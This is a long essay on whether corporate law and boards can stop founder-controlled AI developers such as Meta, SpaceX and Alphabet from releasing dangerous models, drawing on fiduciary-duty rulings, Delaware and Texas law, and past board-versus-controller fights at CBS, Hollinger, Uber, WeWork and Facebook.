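Suppose a model would earn its developer $5 billion and help criminals do $50 billion of damage, for which the developer would pay $2 billion. Releasing it would leave shareholders $3 billion better off and everyone else $48 billion worse off. If the release is legal, directors who approve it have probably not breached any duty to shareholders.

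A board could stop an AI release over safety concerns by citing the risk of new regulation or a ruined reputation, because judges accept almost any sensible link between public safety and a company's long-term interests. The law gives directors a good deal of freedom to be cautious but doesn't require them to be.

The firmer limit is that directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, even when the fine would be smaller than the profit.

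James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued, arguing that Meta's directors should consider the harm its business does to the rest of the economy because most investors own shares in many companies. The Court of Chancery dismissed his suit in 2024, holding that a company's directors owe their duties to investors only as shareholders of that company.

### What a founder owes when voting

Founders voting their shares owe the company less than directors making a decision. Laster (2024) defined the difference in *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, a dispute much like the one a blocked AI release might cause.

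Edward Lampert controlled more than half the votes at Sears Hometown, a retailer with one business losing money and another that had just returned to profit. A committee of independent directors planned to liquidate the losing business. Lampert thought this would destroy value but couldn't talk the committee out of it. He then used his votes to remove the two directors he thought most committed to the plan and to adopt a bylaw requiring the board to approve it twice, thirty business days apart.

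Other shareholders argued that a controller may never obstruct a board in this way. Laster disagreed, but he also rejected the view that controllers can vote however they please. A controller has no enforceable duty to vote for a change, but one who does must not harm the company or its other shareholders intentionally or through gross negligence. Directors must also actually believe that what they do is best for the company.

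Because Lampert had interfered with the board's authority, he had to prove that he had a legitimate aim and had chosen reasonable means. He succeeded because he had discussed the plan with the committee, he had more to lose than any other shareholder, and Laster found that Lampert was right about the plan's flaws. Lampert then bought out the other shareholders and had to prove that the deal was fair. He couldn't, and he owed them $18.3 million even though he seems to have sincerely thought the price was fair.

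If Zuckerberg dismissed directors for blocking a model, he would be in the position in which Lampert won. He would have to show that he honestly and reasonably believed the release was good for Meta, and he could cite competition from other developers, the opinion of his own Chief AI Officer and the size of his stake. He would be at serious risk of losing if messages showed that he expected the model to damage Meta and wanted it released anyway. Unlike Lampert, he is also a director and chief executive, so he would owe a director's full duties when he ordered the release itself. The business judgment rule would usually protect that order.

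The ruling prohibits some behaviour and puts the burden of proof on the founder, but it comes from a trial court on a point that was unsettled. The law firm Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review* notes that Laster did not decide how closely to examine a controller who acts on a "clear day", with no dispute under way. A founder who waited some months and then quietly dropped the directors might face an easier test.

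### The Facebook privacy suit

A privacy case provides the best evidence of how these duties work against a founder. In 2012 Facebook, as Meta was then called, agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to get users' permission before sharing their data. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, later obtained the data of tens of millions of users. Facebook paid a $5 billion fine in 2019 for breaking the agreement.

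Shareholders first sued in April 2018. Their two main claims were that the directors had failed to correct repeated privacy violations and that they had agreed to the $5 billion deal partly to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Claim of User Privacy Lapses for $190 Million* (2025). If the second claim is true, the directors clearly put a controller ahead of the company. The defendants included Zuckerberg, the former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg, and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, according to *$190M Settlement Secured in Case Against Meta* by Scott+Scott, the shareholders' lawyers.

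The trial began on 16 July 2025 and was due to last eight days, but the two sides settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg testified. The case was the first *Caremark* oversight claim to reach trial, almost thirty years after that ruling.

Four months later the parties disclosed the settlement amount, $190 million. That was about 2.4% of the $8 billion shareholders had once sought, according to Hals's report for Reuters. The board also agreed to change its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers. The court had approved the deal by April 2026.

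In a derivative suit, the money goes to the company. Zuckerberg owns about 14% of Meta, so he gained indirectly from a payment that settled claims against him. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that insurers will pay under the deal, so the defendants probably lost little of their own money.

Because the case settled, no judge decided whether the directors had ignored warnings or overpaid to protect Zuckerberg, or how his voting control affected them. Andreessen is still on Meta's board.

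The case may still worry directors, since seven years of litigation and the prospect of testifying are unpleasant even when an insurer pays. But the shareholders had advantages that those in an AI case might lack. Facebook had broken a specific agreement with a regulator, and the resulting fine gave them a loss to claim. Shareholders would have a much weaker basis for a suit after a near miss, or after a disaster whose victims were all outside the company.

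### Delaware since 2025

Delaware amended its company law in March 2025 through Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), after several companies had moved to other states or considered it. The best-known part protects deals between a company and its controller. If informed, disinterested directors or disinterested shareholders approve such a deal, other shareholders generally can't get damages or a court order against it. A controller who wants to take the company private needs both approvals. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld these protections in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* on 27 February 2026, including for deals made before the law passed (Cooley, 2026).

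The law on deals between a controlling founder and the company matters less to AI safety than its fame suggests. An ordinary model release isn't such a deal, and the business judgment rule already protected it.

Two lesser-known changes matter more. Controllers no longer owe damages for carelessness, so courts can now enforce Laster's rule against gross negligence through orders but not damages. The amendments also limit which company records shareholders can inspect, which Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) describes as a limit on vexatious demands. Shareholders can generally still get board minutes and papers given to directors, but emails and messages are harder to get.

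The remaining records are enough to show that a board never discussed a danger, which is how the shareholders in *Marchand* succeeded. They are much less useful if an executive warned the founder in a private message and nobody told the board. The evidence about Meta's chatbots for teenagers was of that kind and came out through a state's lawsuit.

Delaware's courts will still stop a founder when control is at stake. The Court of Chancery has blocked a share restructuring at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that would have preserved its founders' control. It has also set a January hearing on Meta's plan to create non-voting shares, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*. In such cases the founder gains something the other shareholders don't, a kind of conflict that judges have long experience with. A profitable but dangerous AI model would not create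 that conflict, because the founder and the other shareholders would both benefit from it.

Meta could also leave Delaware. Verdict relayed a report that the company had discussed reincorporating in Texas or another state, and Zuckerberg has enough votes to approve a move if the board proposed one. Delaware's Supreme Court made leaving easier in 2025, when it let Tripadvisor's controller move that company to Nevada. The court applied the business judgment rule because nobody had shown that the move was meant to escape a particular claim.

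### SpaceX and Texas law

SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla. A year later Texas passed Senate Bill 29, which gave companies new ways to limit shareholder lawsuits, and SpaceX uses several of them.

SpaceX's most restrictive limit on shareholder lawsuits is a bylaw that allows a derivative suit only from a shareholder, or a group acting together, with at least 3% of its shares. SpaceX valued such a stake at about $53 billion at the offering price. Besides Musk, funds connected to Antonio Gracias own enough, with about 503 million shares, or 3.8%, although Fortune (2026) concluded that probably only Musk would. Gracias would have little reason to sue, because he is a SpaceX director and an old ally of Musk, and his firm leases computing equipment to xAI under contracts worth about $20.2 billion over their lifetimes.

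Other investors could pool their shares, but they would need about one in every eighteen of the shares Musk doesn't own. A few very large funds might manage that if they all wanted to sue. An individual investor or a single pension fund has almost no chance of holding enough alone.

A federal court has already enforced a limit like this one. Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned 200 shares in Southwest Airlines, complained to its board in April 2025 about the end of free checked bags. SB 29 took effect on 14 May, and the board adopted a 3% ownership threshold two days later, according to The Texas Lawbook. Gusinsky sued in July. The court dismissed his case in March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Federal court upholds law allowing Texas companies to set minimum ownership requirement* (2026). Directors in Texas can therefore adopt a threshold after a shareholder complains, provided they do so before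 the shareholder sues.

A shareholder with 3% would still need a strong case. Texas law presumes that directors acted properly in "taking or declining to take any action". The shareholder must rebut that presumption and prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Under this test, it would be hard to hold directors liable for failing to ask about a dangerous model, unless the failure was deliberate.

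SpaceX's bylaws require shareholders to take disputes to the Texas Business Court first. A dispute goes to private arbitration in Houston only if another court has refused, in a final decision, to transfer it to the Business Court. Arbitration is therefore a fallback, although news reports, such as the one by Sen, Kerber and McGee for Reuters, have described it as mandatory. The bylaws also rule out juries and class actions. Any court challenge to an arbitration award must stay under seal as far as the law allows, so the public might learn little about a safety dispute that went to arbitration.

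At Meta or Alphabet, investors who believe the company misled them about a model's safety can sue together for their losses under federal securities law. SpaceX's ban on class actions means its investors would have to sue one by one. Nobody has yet tested SpaceX's rules, and lawyers expect challenges, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*.

SpaceX's charter also lets Musk and his other companies compete with SpaceX in any line of business, removing a duty that would otherwise bind him. If SpaceX's directors blocked a project, he couldn't simply take its model elsewhere, because the company owns it, but he could build a similar one at Tesla or a new firm.

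### Stopping a release or letting it go

A director who votes to stop an unsafe release faces slightly less legal risk than one who lets it go ahead. How much less depends mostly on what the second director knew.

| What the director does | Risk in Delaware (Meta, Alphabet) | Risk in Texas (SpaceX) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the release after weighing the evidence | Almost none | Almost none |
| Approves it after weighing the evidence | Very low, even if it ends badly | Very low |
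| Makes no effort to hear about safety | Real, if the company suffers serious harm | Low, unless the neglect was deliberate |
| Consciously ignores a clear warning | Real | Lower, because the shareholder must prove more and needs 3% |
| Knowingly lets the company break the law | Highest | Highest, but few shareholders can sue |

Most directors who give way to a founder would read the safety team's objection, hear the founder's reply, and decide that the founder had the better argument. A court would almost never second-guess them, even if they privately wanted to keep their seats, because a shareholder would have to prove that motive.

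The difference in legal risk is therefore unlikely to change many votes. Suppose, with invented figures, that yielding to the founder carries a 5% chance of a disaster that leads to a serious lawsuit, and that such a lawsuit has a 10% chance of costing the director $1 million that insurance doesn't cover. The expected cost is $5,000. A board seat at a company this size pays far more than that each year, and a director who opposes the founder may lose it. Neither Delaware nor Texas law entitles a dismissed director to get the seat back just because the director decided carefully.

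Still, replacing directors to reverse their decision changes the legal position of their successors. If Meta's directors stop a model and record their reasons, the directors Zuckerberg chooses to replace them will find a detailed warning in the minutes, which shareholders can still inspect. The new directors could safely approve the release only if they examined those reasons and had a good answer to them. If they ignored the warning and the model then did Meta serious damage, shareholders would have the kind of evidence that oversight claims usually lack. The same minutes would be equally strong evidence at SpaceX, but someone with $53 billion of shares would have to bring the case.

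## What happened when boards opposed founders who held the votes

In five well-documented conflicts between 2003 and 2019, holding the votes was a great advantage but did not guarantee victory. Controllers gave way when they needed other people's money or had broken a contract. Of the five controllers, Shari Redstone inherited her position instead of founding a company, and Travis Kalanick never had a majority of the votes himself.

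### CBS

In 2018, Redstone controlled about 79.6% of the votes at the broadcaster CBS through National Amusements, a family company that owned only 10.3% of the stock. She also controlled Viacom, a weaker media company, and wanted the two to merge. She had replaced five Viacom directors by written consent in 2016. Later that year, CBS's independent directors rejected a merger, partly because she wouldn't let the combined company operate free of her control for five years.

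Redstone tried again in 2018 to get the merger approved. On 13 May a committee of independent CBS directors rejected it and, expecting her to replace them, proposed giving all shareholders new voting shares. Most CBS shares had no vote, so the plan would have cut Redstone's share of the vote from about 80% to 17%, bringing it closer to her economic stake, which would not have changed. The plan would take effect only if the courts allowed it.

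The directors asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to stop Redstone from interfering before the board voted on the dividend on 17 May. About an hour before the hearing, she changed the bylaws by written consent to require 90% of the directors to approve such a dividend at two meetings at least twenty business days apart. That meant thirteen votes on a board of fourteen, so her company's three designees could block it.

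Bouchard (2018) refused to give the directors an emergency order in *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al*. Bouchard found that they had a plausible claim, partly because CBS had told investors for years that it had an independent board. But they didn't show the other two things required, that they faced imminent harm a court couldn't repair later and that they would suffer more without the order than Redstone would with it. Bouchard reasoned that the court could later undo an improper removal, bylaw or merger, and that earlier cases let controllers act first to protect their control.

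The ruling is more encouraging for a board trying to stop an AI release than it was for CBS. The directors would have a better argument about irreparable harm, because a judge who could reinstate them later could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. They would still have to show harm to the company as well as the public. A published reversal right could also help with the first test. If Meta had told investors that its board could stop a dangerous model, dismissing directors for doing so would look more like a broken promise. The controller's right to act first would still be a serious obstacle.

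CBS's board declared the dividend anyway, and National Amusements countersued. Leslie Moonves, the chairman and chief executive, had led the opposition to the merger. In September 2018 he left over allegations of misconduct, and the two sides settled. Six other directors left and six new ones joined, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Moonves Out at CBS, NAI Settlement Reached, $20M 'MeToo' Donation Planned*. Redstone helped choose the new directors, sources told Axios. In return, she agreed not to propose a merger for two years unless two-thirds of the directors unaffiliated with her company asked for one.

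Shareholders later alleged that she was promoting the merger again within four months. The Delaware Court of Chancery recounted their allegations in *In re CBS Corporation Stockholder Class Action and Derivative Litigation* (2021) and let most of their claims proceed without deciding whether they were true. The companies merged in December 2019, and the suit ended in a $167.5 million settlement, according to *KTMC Resolves Unfair CBS/Viacom Merger Litigation for $167.5 Million*, an account by Kessler Topaz, one of the shareholders' law firms.

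The directors had still delayed Redstone for about three years, far longer than the hours or weeks that directors could delay a model at Meta or SpaceX. But a merger legally needs board approval and a model release doesn't, so a founder who replaced the directors could release a model with far less formality.

### Hollinger

Conrad Black had an economic stake of about 15% in Hollinger International but controlled 72.8% of the votes. The company published the *Chicago Sun-Times* and London's *Daily Telegraph*. He was its chairman and chief executive and had chosen most of its outside directors, including the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger.

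In 2003 a large investor questioned payments of more than $70 million to Black and other executives, supposedly for promising not to compete with the company. A board committee found no evidence that the directors had approved any such agreements. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004), Black could have removed the directors, but he knew that this would have serious personal consequences and that the directors might first strip him of his offices and go to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

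Black instead signed an agreement in November 2003 to resign as chief executive, repay the money and lead a search for a deal, such as a sale of the company, that would benefit all its shareholders. Almost immediately, he began secretly negotiating to sell his own holding company, and with it control of Hollinger International, to the British brothers David and Frederick Barclay.

When the directors considered ways to stop Black's sale, he threatened to remove them all. He then changed the bylaws so that major decisions needed every director's consent, including his own. The independent directors still adopted a rights plan, a defence that makes it prohibitively expensive to buy control of a company without the board's agreement. A month later the Court of Chancery blocked the sale, struck down the bylaws and upheld the rights plan.

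The Delaware Supreme Court agreed on appeal in *Black, et al. v. Hollinger, et al* (2005). It also upheld judgments of nearly $30 million against Black and his holding company, but limited its approval of the rights plan to the case's "specific, rather extreme, circumstances".

The case shows that even directors chosen by a controller may defy him, at least when the SEC is investigating and they too could get into trouble for doing nothing. But they won because Black had taken for himself an opportunity that belonged to the company and broken a signed contract. A founder could release a dangerous but profitable model without doing either of these things.

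### Uber and WeWork

Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, had about 16% of the votes in 2017, but this understates his influence. According to the venture capital firm Benchmark, he and his allies had controlled most of a class of shares whose holders filled seven of the board's eleven seats. He could personally choose the directors for three of them. Benchmark alleged in its *Verified Complaint* (2017) that he had obtained this right by hiding misconduct at the company.

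Uber's crisis began in February 2017, when Susan Fowler, a former engineer, published a blog post describing sexual harassment at the company. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car business, sued Uber that month over stolen trade secrets. In June, Benchmark and four other investors, who together held about 40% of the votes, told Uber's CEO, Travis Kalanick, to resign "immediately and permanently". The full letter is in Bloomberg's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019).

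Kalanick resigned that evening, although the five investors didn't have a majority either. Benchmark says it held off on suing him or joining other shareholders in a public campaign to remove him, in return for his written promises about future directors. Two days later he gave himself one of the three board seats he controlled. He then refused to sign the agreement that would have made his promises binding on the other two seats.

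In October all eleven Uber directors, including Kalanick, voted to give each share one vote, but only if the Japanese investor SoftBank completed a planned investment. The change would reduce his share of the votes from 16% to 11%, according to BuzzFeed News' *Uber Searches For Harmony After Board Limits The Power Of Its Former*. It took effect when a group led by SoftBank bought $9.3 billion of stock, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Uber completes sale of $9.3B in stock led by SoftBank*.

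WeWork is a better test of whether votes decide the outcome, because Adam Neumann, its co-founder and chief executive, held a majority of them. Fortune (2019) reported that the office-rental company was losing money and needed to raise at least $3 billion by going public. SoftBank had invested in January 2019 at a valuation of $47 billion, but by September the share sale might have valued the company at as little as $15 billion.

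Neumann first tried to win investors over. On 13 September, WeWork said it would cut his special shares from twenty votes each to ten and let the board remove him as chief executive, according to Axios' *WeWork reins in CEO to save IPO* (2019). He would still have had a majority of the votes. WeWork then postponed the share sale, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, led a move to oust him.

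On 24 September 2019, WeWork's directors voted to remove Adam Neumann as chief executive, and he voted with them, according to sources cited in *WeWork's Neumann voted to oust himself as CEO after failed IPO* (Franklin, Sen and Koh, 2019). His special shares fell to three votes each, which ended his voting majority, according to *WeWork's Adam Neumann Resigns Amid IPO Pressures* (GlobeSt, 2019).

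WeWork's parent, The We Company, had warned investors in its prospectus that Neumann could vote his shares in his own interests. He could have tried to replace the directors, but he would then have controlled a loss-making company that had just fallen out with its largest investor.

### Facebook's non-voting shares

In 2016 Zuckerberg wanted to give away most of his wealth without losing control of Facebook. The company planned to issue two non-voting shares for every existing share. Zuckerberg could have sold his new shares, reducing his stake from about 15% to 5%, and kept his majority of the votes. These figures come from Brattle, a consultancy that worked on the shareholders' side of the lawsuit that followed.

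A special committee of directors negotiated with Zuckerberg and recommended the plan, and the full board approved it. More than three-quarters of the minority shareholders voted against it, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, but Zuckerberg's votes alone were enough to pass it. Some of the minority shareholders sued, and Facebook agreed to wait for the outcome of the lawsuit.

*Facebook Abandons Plans to Change Share Structure, Avoiding Lawsuit* (Dow Jones Newswires, 2017) reported that Facebook dropped its plan for a new class of stock in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify. The decision did not reduce his votes. He said the share price had risen so much that he could fund his philanthropy and still keep control for "20 years or more", according to the Daily Herald's *Facebook nixes plan for new stock class ahead of court fight*.

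The committee achieved much less than the lawsuit did. Marc Andreessen was a member, and in a later suit over the plan's cost to Facebook, the Court of Chancery assumed, without deciding, that his conduct had kept the committee from working effectively.

### What decided the five conflicts

| Company | Controller's votes | Result for the controller | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS | 79.6% | Changed the board and got the merger | Her votes, and the loss of the board's main ally |
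| Hollinger | 72.8% | Lost the sale and owed damages | Courts enforcing a contract and legal duties |
| Uber | About 16%, plus allies' votes | Resigned and later lost extra votes | Scandal, other investors' votes and new money |
| WeWork | A majority | Resigned and lost the majority | Need for money |
| Facebook | A majority | Dropped the plan but kept control | A lawsuit, and a higher share price |

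Scandal can hurt either side. It weakened Kalanick, but at CBS it forced out the chief executive who had resisted the controlling shareholder. Boards also can't count on employees to support them. Fowler's account helped bring Kalanick down, but Market Basket employees walked out in support of their dismissed chief executive. OpenAI's staff also backed their dismissed chief executive in November 2023, though that company had no controlling shareholder.

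Five conflicts are too few to show how often controllers lose, and they are known only because they became public. If directors gave way privately in 80 of 100 serious disputes, and controllers lost eight of the 20 that became public, the public record would show controllers losing 40% of the time, although the true figure would be 8%. The record also omits founders who quietly take a director's advice, which creates some bias in the other direction.

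All five conflicts concerned money, control or executives' conduct, and none was about whether a product was safe to release. Investors had a financial reason to fight, but they might have much less reason to oppose a profitable AI model whose risks fell mostly on other people.

### The same pressures at Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet

Outsiders had the most influence when a controlling shareholder wanted something that votes alone could not provide, such as new investment or a deal that would survive in court. A controlling shareholder usually needs neither to release a finished AI model.

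Meta and Alphabet make large profits from advertising, so neither depends on one investor as WeWork did. They may borrow to pay for AI data centres, but lenders would have little reason to object to a dangerous model unless it threatened the company's ability to repay them.

SpaceX is more exposed to investor pressure because it raised money from the public in June and its AI business has large computing leases to pay for. Its investors had the same chance as WeWork's to insist on changes, but they bought shares even though Musk kept voting control and the limits on shareholder lawsuits. They will have another chance if SpaceX needs a very large sum again.

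The possible merger with Tesla gives outsiders a more immediate opportunity. Tesla's special committee could support the merger only if SpaceX's AI models are put under independent oversight, much as CBS's directors asked for five years of independent management. Redstone refused and eventually got her merger anyway, so the committee would need to be willing to reject the deal.

Courts may yet stop Meta's new plan for non-voting shares, but an ordinary model release would be much harder to challenge. Other boards may not be able to copy CBS's dividend. CBS's directors said their charter allowed them to dilute the controller, unlike the charters of some other controlled companies. At SpaceX, Musk would keep his majority even if the directors issued every remaining Class A share to others.

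Investors other than the founders have weaker contract rights at all three companies than they had at Uber, where agreements gave particular investors board seats. Alphabet's 2025 settlement with shareholders is also binding, but it covers compliance, not decisions to release a model.

Public scandal has led Meta to change its chatbots' rules and xAI to change Grok. Both products were already in use, so this pressure came too late to prevent the first harm.

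The people needed to finish or run a model could resign earlier rather than work on it. Their resignations would have the most effect before the model was ready, since a founder may need only a small team to release a finished one.

Alphabet is the only one of the three companies where investors could repeat what Uber's investors did. The five who wrote to Travis Kalanick demanding his resignation held about 40% of Uber's votes, and Alphabet's shareholders other than Page and Brin hold 47.3% of Alphabet's.

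## The argument that founder control protects safety

Outside investors have little power over Zuckerberg, over Musk, or over Page and Brin when those two agree. This is bad for safety only if investors would have used more power to demand caution. Defenders of founder control can reply that investors would more often demand speed. Their argument has four premises:

1. Caution about an AI model can reduce profit in the short run, because a developer that delays a release gives up sales and may lose customers to rivals.
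2. Dispersed shareholders punish a chief executive who gives up that profit.
3. A founder with secure votes can ignore them.
4. Some founders with that freedom will choose caution.

If all four are true, founder control will sometimes lead to a cautious decision that a company with dispersed shareholders wouldn't have made. To show that founder control makes AI safer on the whole, its defenders would also have to show that founders use their freedom for caution more than for haste.

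### Sources of the argument

Page and Brin gave the best-known version of the argument in 2004, when Google went public. In Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, they warned that outside pressure tempts companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations. They expected Google to do good things for the world even if it had to "forgo some short term gains", and wrote that the dual-class structure would help it meet its responsibility to the world. As precedent, they cited newspapers such as *The New York Times*, whose owners had used similar structures to concentrate on serious news.

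Google's founders repeated the long-term argument in their *2011 Founders' Letter*, when they proposed non-voting shares. More than 85% of the Class A votes cast went against the proposal, but the founders' own votes carried it (Libbey, 2026, *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote*).

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), Goshen and Hamdani argue that a founder may see value in a plan that outside investors can't yet judge, and needs control to carry it out before they lose patience. If the plan works, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares. Applying this theory to safety requires a further argument, because many of the people who benefit from a safer model own no shares.

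Meta's board opposed equal voting in 2026 partly because the current structure allows a long-term focus, according to Boardroom Alpha. Alphabet's board cited strategic flexibility. Both are business arguments, but they would also apply to a decision to delay a model.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted founder control when it went public in 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a single share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on almost all shareholder decisions. Before the offering, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from shareholder pressure. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity",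 so at least one developer that takes such risks seriously seems to accept part of the argument. But a separate trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, so the founders can't use their votes to replace a majority of the board.

### Whether shareholders punish caution

Zuckerberg told employees in July 2019 that he would have lost his job without voting control (Newton, 2019, *Read the full transcript of Mark Zuckerberg's leaked internal Facebook meetings*). He was referring to his refusal to sell Facebook to Yahoo for $1 billion in 2006, when Facebook had about 10 million users and its rival Myspace had 100 million. By his account, the board was "super upset" and almost his whole management team quit.

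The refusal made Facebook's shareholders far richer, so it fits Goshen and Hamdani's theory well. But it had nothing to do with safety, and Facebook was still private, so it had no dispersed public shareholders who could punish anyone.

Another example from the same meeting is more relevant. Facebook's research had found that passively watching content did less for people's well-being than contact with friends. The company changed what it showed users, and one change cut viral video viewing by 50 million hours a day. Zuckerberg said Facebook later lost $100 billion of market value in one day because of this "and a number of other reasons". He said he didn't know whether he could have made the change without voting control, and that he might have been fired.

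Reports from the time suggest that caution played a smaller part in that loss. The shares fell 19% on 26 July 2018, after Facebook missed its revenue forecast and warned of slower growth, according to *Facebook shares sink on perfect storm of bad news* (2018). Axios' *Facebook says privacy, security updates are hitting its business* (2018) reported that the company's explanations included exchange rates, a shift towards private messaging and new privacy options for users. Zuckerberg also said that spending on security would begin to reduce profits. Investors may well have disliked paying for privacy and security, but they were also reacting to plenty of other bad news.

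Shareholders can also punish a company for being careless. An employee at the 2019 meeting said that 68% of outside shareholders had tried to remove Zuckerberg as chairman. This was after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, so at least some of them presumably thought Facebook had been careless with users' data.

The votes at Alphabet suggest that shareholders are more indifferent than hostile to caution on AI. At most 11.5% of the votes outside Class B supported writing AI oversight into a committee's charter, but a shareholder who doesn't care about oversight won't necessarily punish a delay. The premise that shareholders would punish a delay is plausible if it is long and expensive, and much less so if it is a few weeks of extra testing.

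### What secure votes don't change

A founder with a majority of the votes needn't fear dismissal by shareholders, but may still care a great deal about the share price. Meta's latest plan for non-voting shares, for example, gives Zuckerberg a new reason to want a high share price. Under Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026), every shareholder is due to receive one non-voting share for each share already held. Later payouts of non-voting shares depend partly on "extraordinary stock price targets", and would give Zuckerberg more stock that he could eventually sell without losing votes. Musk has a similar incentive at SpaceX, where some of his restricted shares vest only if he meets performance conditions.

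Founder control also doesn't shield a company from competition. If Meta delays a model and a competitor doesn't, Meta may lose customers and researchers even if Zuckerberg's voting control is secure. A founder who wants to be first to build superintelligence may feel this pressure more strongly than a hired executive would.

The new shares could also fund faster AI development. *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) points out that Meta can use them to buy companies, recruit AI researchers or raise cash without diluting Zuckerberg's control. Even under the old structure, Meta could have raised about $700 billion in equity before he lost his voting majority, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). He could therefore already have funded an enormous amount of AI spending while keeping control, and investors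 who thought Meta was moving too fast could not have voted to slow it down.

### The same freedom used for haste

In their 2004 letter, Page and Brin promised boldness as well as restraint. They wrote that they would fund projects with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars, and that Google would release improvements immediately instead of delaying them to smooth its results. Shareholders can reasonably accept a project with a 90% chance of failure because they can lose only what they invested, but the failure of a dangerous AI model could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

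Zuckerberg's decisions about chatbots show that the same founder can both go against safety staff's warnings and favor limits. He approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to internal documents described in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). But he also opposed "explicit" conversations between chatbots and minors, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. Meta disputes the state's account.

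New Mexico's case against Meta ended with orders for $942 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. The case covered children's safety on Facebook and Instagram more broadly, so the total doesn't show what the jury or the court thought of the chatbot evidence. Meta has also agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion over ten years to resolve litigation over teenagers' mental health, Libbey reports. Meta's founder has had secure control for two decades, so he was free to consider these risks over the long term. The payments are evidence against the idea that long-term control reliably produces caution, although they don't prove that he failed to consider the risks in this way, because a company may settle weak claims.

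### Musk on being removable

Musk has argued for a founder with less than full control. In January 2024 he wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, which would be "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned." Without that share, he would prefer to build products outside Tesla. In July 2025 he told analysts he feared that activist shareholders would remove him, but said they should be able to throw him out if he went "crazy". *Elon Musk wants more control of Tesla* (Gerut, 2025) reports both remarks.

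If Musk had 25% of Tesla's votes, defeating him would take slightly more than two-thirds of the other shareholders' votes, which would be difficult but possible. For decisions that required two-thirds of all shares, as some did in 2025, his opponents would need about 89% of the other votes. The board had promised to remove that requirement but hadn't got enough shareholders to vote.

Musk has about 82% of the votes at SpaceX, and nobody can dismiss him without his consent. That is far too much control by the standard he set for Tesla.

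Musk may have changed his mind, or he may think rockets need a longer commitment than cars. But his reason for wanting to be removable at Tesla applies at least as well to SpaceX, which now develops AI models. A founder's judgement can get worse, and other people may notice before the founder does.

### Dual-class companies over time

Dual-class technology companies have earned investors higher average returns than other technology companies in their first three years on the stock market. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) compares 9,253 American companies that went public between 1980 and 2024. The table shows average returns and how they differed from those of the market and of companies with a similar size and book-to-market ratio.

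| Type of company | Number | Three-year return | Against the market | Against similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

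These averages don't show that founder control caused the better returns. Ritter counts any company with two or more share classes as dual-class, whoever controls it. The technology companies also went public at different times. By Ritter's annual counts, 48% of the dual-class ones did so in 2015 or later, compared with 7% of the single-class ones. Comparing returns with the market removes some of the effect of this difference, but probably not all of it.

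Better companies may also find it easier to persuade investors to accept unequal votes. *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes a study that found founder control was more common at younger companies with more valuable patents. Measures of founders' bargaining power also predicted founder control, but did not predict control by anyone else. If investors accept unequal votes mainly from founders they are eager to back, those companies would probably have done well with equal votes too.

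Three years is a short time, and the benefits of founder control may not last. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste followed companies for longer and found that dual-class companies tend to start with a higher valuation than similar single-class ones but lose the advantage within about a decade. Meta has been public for 14 years and Google for 22, so both are past the age at which dual-class companies tend to have this advantage.

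Bebchuk and Kastiel argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that a founder's special insight may fade as the founder ages and technology changes, and that the founder's incentives get worse if their stake in the company shrinks. The founder may still keep control because they enjoy having it, even when giving it up would make the company more valuable.

Meta's latest share plan fits this prediction. Independent directors tried to negotiate terms that would eventually end Zuckerberg's special votes, and he refused, according to Libbey. A special committee of independent directors still recommended the plan unanimously. Zuckerberg's holding companies, with 56.1% of the votes, then approved it by written consent, without a shareholder meeting. (This suggests that he could replace Meta's directors in the same way.)

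None of this research provides much evidence about safety, because share prices mostly don't reflect harm that the company doesn't pay for. A high valuation could therefore result from good judgement or from a willingness to impose risks on others.

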